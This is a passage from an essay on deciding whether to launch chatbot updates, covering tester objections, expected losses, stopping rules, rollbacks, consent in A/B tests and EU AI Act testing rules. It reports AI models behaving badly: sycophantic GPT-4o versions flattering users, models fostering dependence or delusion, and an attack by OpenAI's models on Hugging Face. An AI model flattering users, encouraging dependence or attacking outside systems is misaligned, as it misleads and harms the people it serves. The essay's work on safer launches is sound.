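If the A/B test then favors the new version, we can use Bayes' rule to update the odds of a fault, which are 60 to 90, or 2 to 3, after the objection. We multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of faulty versions that win their A/B tests divided by the share of sound versions that do. If 90% of both kinds win, the ratio is 1 and the chance of a fault stays at 40%. If users enjoy the fault, so that 90% of faulty versions win but only 70% of sound ones, the good result raises the chance of a fault to 46%.

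These conclusions depend heavily on how often testers object to sound models. Lambert pointed out that models often seem odd and usually turn out only slightly worse than they should be. If testers objected to half of all sound models, an objection would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to only about 12%, and OpenAI would have had a better excuse for ignoring it.

A company can measure how often its testers are right by recording their verdicts before the metrics arrive and later checking which candidates were faulty. Launches alone provide too few cases for this. By May 2025, for example, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But testers could also judge the many versions that engineers build and never release.

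Testers should also write their verdicts separately. Two independent objections would raise the chance of a fault to 80%, but the second counts for much less if that tester has already read the first.

A tester's objection is most useful when it leads to a check. If a tester says that the model agrees too eagerly, staff can grade a few thousand replies for flattery. Suppose this check finds a problem in 80% of faulty candidate models and 5% of sound ones. If the chance of a fault was 40% beforehand, a bad result would raise it to 91% and a clean one would lower it to 12%. The company would learn far more from either result than from another week of thumbs-up ratings.

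### Waiting, launching and reversing

The company can compare its choices by assigning a loss to each bad outcome. Suppose the loss is 100 units for launching a faulty model, 5 for delaying any launch by a week, and 30 for dropping a sound update, because users would go without the improvements. The table shows the expected loss for each choice.

| Choice | Testers did not object (4.7% chance of a fault) | Testers objected (40%) |
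|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 4.7 | 40 |
| Grade replies for a week, then decide | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| Drop the update | 28.6 | 18 |

The 13.9 is the sum of 5 for the delay, 8 for faulty models that the check misses, and 0.9 for sound updates that the company drops by mistake. With these invented figures, the company should launch if its testers are content and spend a week checking if they object. An objection can justify a short delay even if it isn't convincing enough to justify dropping the update.

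The harm from launching a faulty model depends on how many people it reaches and how long the company takes to withdraw it. If a fault leads one user in a million to make a harmful decision each day, it will harm about 500 people a day on a service with 500 million users. Withdrawing a model can take time even when an old version is available. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

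A rollback also can't undo what people have done on the model's advice. Someone who has left a job or stopped taking a medicine may not be able to go back, and may not learn that the company withdrew the model.

A model becomes harder to withdraw as users grow attached to it. Few people would have grown fond of a version that lasted four days, but many protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o after more than a year. If a model encourages dependence, the people it harms most may also argue hardest for keeping it. A developer should look most closely for such faults in the first weeks, while the model is still fairly easy to withdraw.

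Delaying a launch can also harm people. If OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved replies to people in distress as much as the company estimated, each week of delay would have left those people with a worse model. A company therefore has to compare a new version with the one people already use, which may have faults of its own.

### Rules to settle before the trial

A company should decide in advance what results would stop a launch, as with the limits in the four-week trial described earlier. It is most tempted to excuse a bad result just after receiving it, when staff have finished the work and the launch date is close.

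Severe faults need a simpler rule because a small trial will contain only a few cases. Suppose the company will tolerate one severe reply in 100,000 conversations, and each stage of its rollout has 100,000 conversations. It could agree to stop if it finds four or more severe replies in a stage. At the tolerated rate, each stage would have about a 2% chance of stopping the rollout. If the true rate were five times as high, the rule would stop the rollout in the first stage 73% of the time, and by the end of the second stage 93% of the time. These figures assume the company's graders find every case.

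Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. When there is no real difference between two groups, a company that checks once at the usual 5% level will still find a significant one 5% of the time. If it checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, that rises to about 19%. This may be acceptable when the company is looking for signs of harm, since a false alarm only delays the launch. But the company shouldn't end a trial early because the results look good. Those results could be due to chance, and slow faults would have no time to appear.

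The pauses between stages should be long enough for evidence to come in and for someone to read it. OpenAI needed two days to recognise the flattery in its April update, even though the whole public was using it, so pausing for a few hours at 5% of users would probably achieve little. If the developer has capped conversation length, as Microsoft did with Bing, it should treat each increase as a stage too. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and minor updates should get the same care.

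In its 2025 post, OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. This is better than assuming that behavior is acceptable unless a test fails. But the company did not say who would give approval, whether executives could overrule a refusal, or what level of flattery would block a launch. Without those details, it is hard for outsiders to check its promise to act on qualitative evidence.

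The person who can refuse a launch should not have a growth target, because a flattering version of a model can look like a success to a product team that tracks how often users return, as OpenAI's did. Anyone who overrules a refusal should have to give written reasons, so that staff can later see whose judgment was better.

Outside evaluators could put more pressure on a company, though in September 2026 their role was still unclear. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was talking with groups including METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later OpenAI announced the plan without naming a partner or setting terms of access.

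Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and agreed to pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but neither was available. An evaluator with so much income at stake may hesitate to recommend a delay. Even a fully independent evaluator with the right to publish can embarrass a company but can't stop a launch unless the company agrees in advance to give it that power.

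Finally, the developer needs an older version that it can restore quickly. Staff should rehearse the switch, measure how long it takes, and keep enough computing capacity free. They should also test the older version for the same fault, since the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. New standing instructions to the model can reduce a fault within hours, but they are a temporary measure.

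### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI has long defended a policy it calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually more capable models and learning from how people use each one. Supporters argue that developers can't predict every use, that small steps are easier to correct than large ones, and that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adjust.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 supports the first argument. The company wrote that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice, especially about subtle matters such as tone. No trial in 2024 could have shown how much people would rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year later.

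Critics object that this policy makes the public the test group. The people who receive the bad answers did not volunteer, and many don't know that the company is still learning how the model behaves. The benefits and harms also fall on different people, since a user whom the model has drawn into a delusion gains little from a better version released three months later. The developer earns money from every release, so it has a reason to describe a launch as research even when it has no plan to study the results.

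The disagreement depends largely on whether a smaller or safer test could have provided the same information. Replaying old conversations could have revealed the flattery of April 2025. Only real use can reveal dependence that grows over months, or uses that nobody has thought of. Iterative deployment is a good argument for releasing a model when only real use can resolve the remaining uncertainties, but not for skipping a check that takes an afternoon.

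A full launch is also a weak experiment, because it leaves no comparison group. A developer that wants to learn from real use should prefer a long, gradual release that keeps a random group on the old version. This would expose fewer people to the new version and produce better evidence.

### Consent

According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media users in A/B tests do not give consent and rarely know they are taking part. The paper describes the risk as usually minimal, because most tests compare messages or formats. For sensitive topics, or methods that people might consider manipulative, it suggests using a platform where researchers can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

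The best-known dispute about this concerns Facebook. According to Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback*, the company altered people's news feeds for one week in January 2012, without telling them, to find out whether emotions spread between users. *Informed consent and the ethics of the Facebook news feed study* (Chiong, 2014) puts the number of people at 689,003. Those who saw fewer negative posts then wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

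The researchers published the results in June 2014, and many users, journalists and other researchers were furious. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, the two main complaints were that people had given no consent beyond accepting Facebook's standard terms of service and that nobody outside the project had carried out a meaningful ethical review. The journal soon issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about informed consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

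Facebook's defenders could reply that the company was always choosing which posts people saw. If it had given everyone a more cheerful feed, it would have affected far more people and probably caused less anger. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found this pattern across 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everybody untested policy A, or giving everybody untested policy B, but disapproved of randomly assigning people to A or B to learn which was better.

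Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue that a statistical problem produced the result. They tested seven of the original paper's nine scenarios and argue that correcting the problem removes the aversion in all seven.

Averages can mislead here. Suppose Ana rates policy A at 5 and policy B at 3, while Ben rates them the other way round. Each policy averages 4. If both rate the experiment at 3, because it might give someone the policy they like less, the experiment looks less popular than either policy. But neither of them rates the experiment below the policy they like less. The original researchers replied that some aversion remained after a correction of this kind.

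*Critical Condition* reports six studies by the same three critics. Participants who accepted every policy in a corporate experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, though less so than the policy.

A team led by Mazar repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repetition had reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the variations had changed several things at once. People probably do dislike some experiments because they are experiments, but it's unclear how often.

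If Meyer and her colleagues are right, public anger at secret tests is a bad reason to launch a model untested, since an untested launch also exposes people without asking them, and it exposes everyone. If their critics are right, an A/B test is about as acceptable as the worst version in it, so users may tolerate a secret comparison of two reasonable models, but few would accept one that included a version the company's own staff suspected of encouraging delusions. A serious objection from hands-on testers should therefore delay the A/B test as well as the launch. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this in 2025, when it wrote that hands-on testing should count for more before any user gets a model.

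Asking for consent can bias a trial's results. People who agree may differ from those who don't, and someone who knows that the trial is about flattery may become suspicious of every compliment. A reasonable compromise is to tell all users that the company compares versions, let them opt out, and explain the results afterwards. For trials that deliberately study emotional dependence or follow vulnerable people, the developer should get explicit consent and accept a less representative sample.

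### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for testing some AI systems on real people before sale. The Act's reasoning, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, is that such tests speed up development but can affect the people involved, so companies must provide safeguards such as informed consent.

Article 60 covers high-risk systems, which include the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up similar schemes for another group of products, such as cars and aircraft.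 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the start of the extended rules to August 2, 2026.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, sets out the conditions. The main ones are:

- The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may usually go ahead.
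- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent beforehand, after learning the test's purpose, conditions and expected length. The company must record their consent and give them a copy.
- Participants can leave at any time without a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.
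- The company protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and qualified staff with the authority to act oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- After a serious incident, the company reports it and fixes the problem at once, or suspends or ends the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly.

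The consent rule has an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the company must delete their data afterwards. The company is always liable under existing law for damage it causes during the test.

An ordinary A/B test of a chat assistant probably falls outside these rules. A general assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, and Article 60 concerns tests before a system goes on the market, whereas most A/B tests change a product that people already use. But if a company designed an unreleased assistant to screen job applicants or mark exams, testing it on real applicants or students would need an approved plan and, normally, their consent.

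Other parts of the Act do apply to general assistants. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require them to tell users which version they have or whether they are in an experiment. Constantin notes that Article 55 has required adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. That duty concerns risks from the model and doesn't give users a right to refuse an A/B test.

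A developer could still follow most of Article 60 voluntarily. A written plan, a time limit, a right to leave and a recall procedure would suit a trial of a chat assistant. The hardest condition to meet would be that the system's recommendations can be reversed. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom a program wrongly rejected, while a chatbot's developer can't undo the harm when a user has followed its advice and lost a friend.
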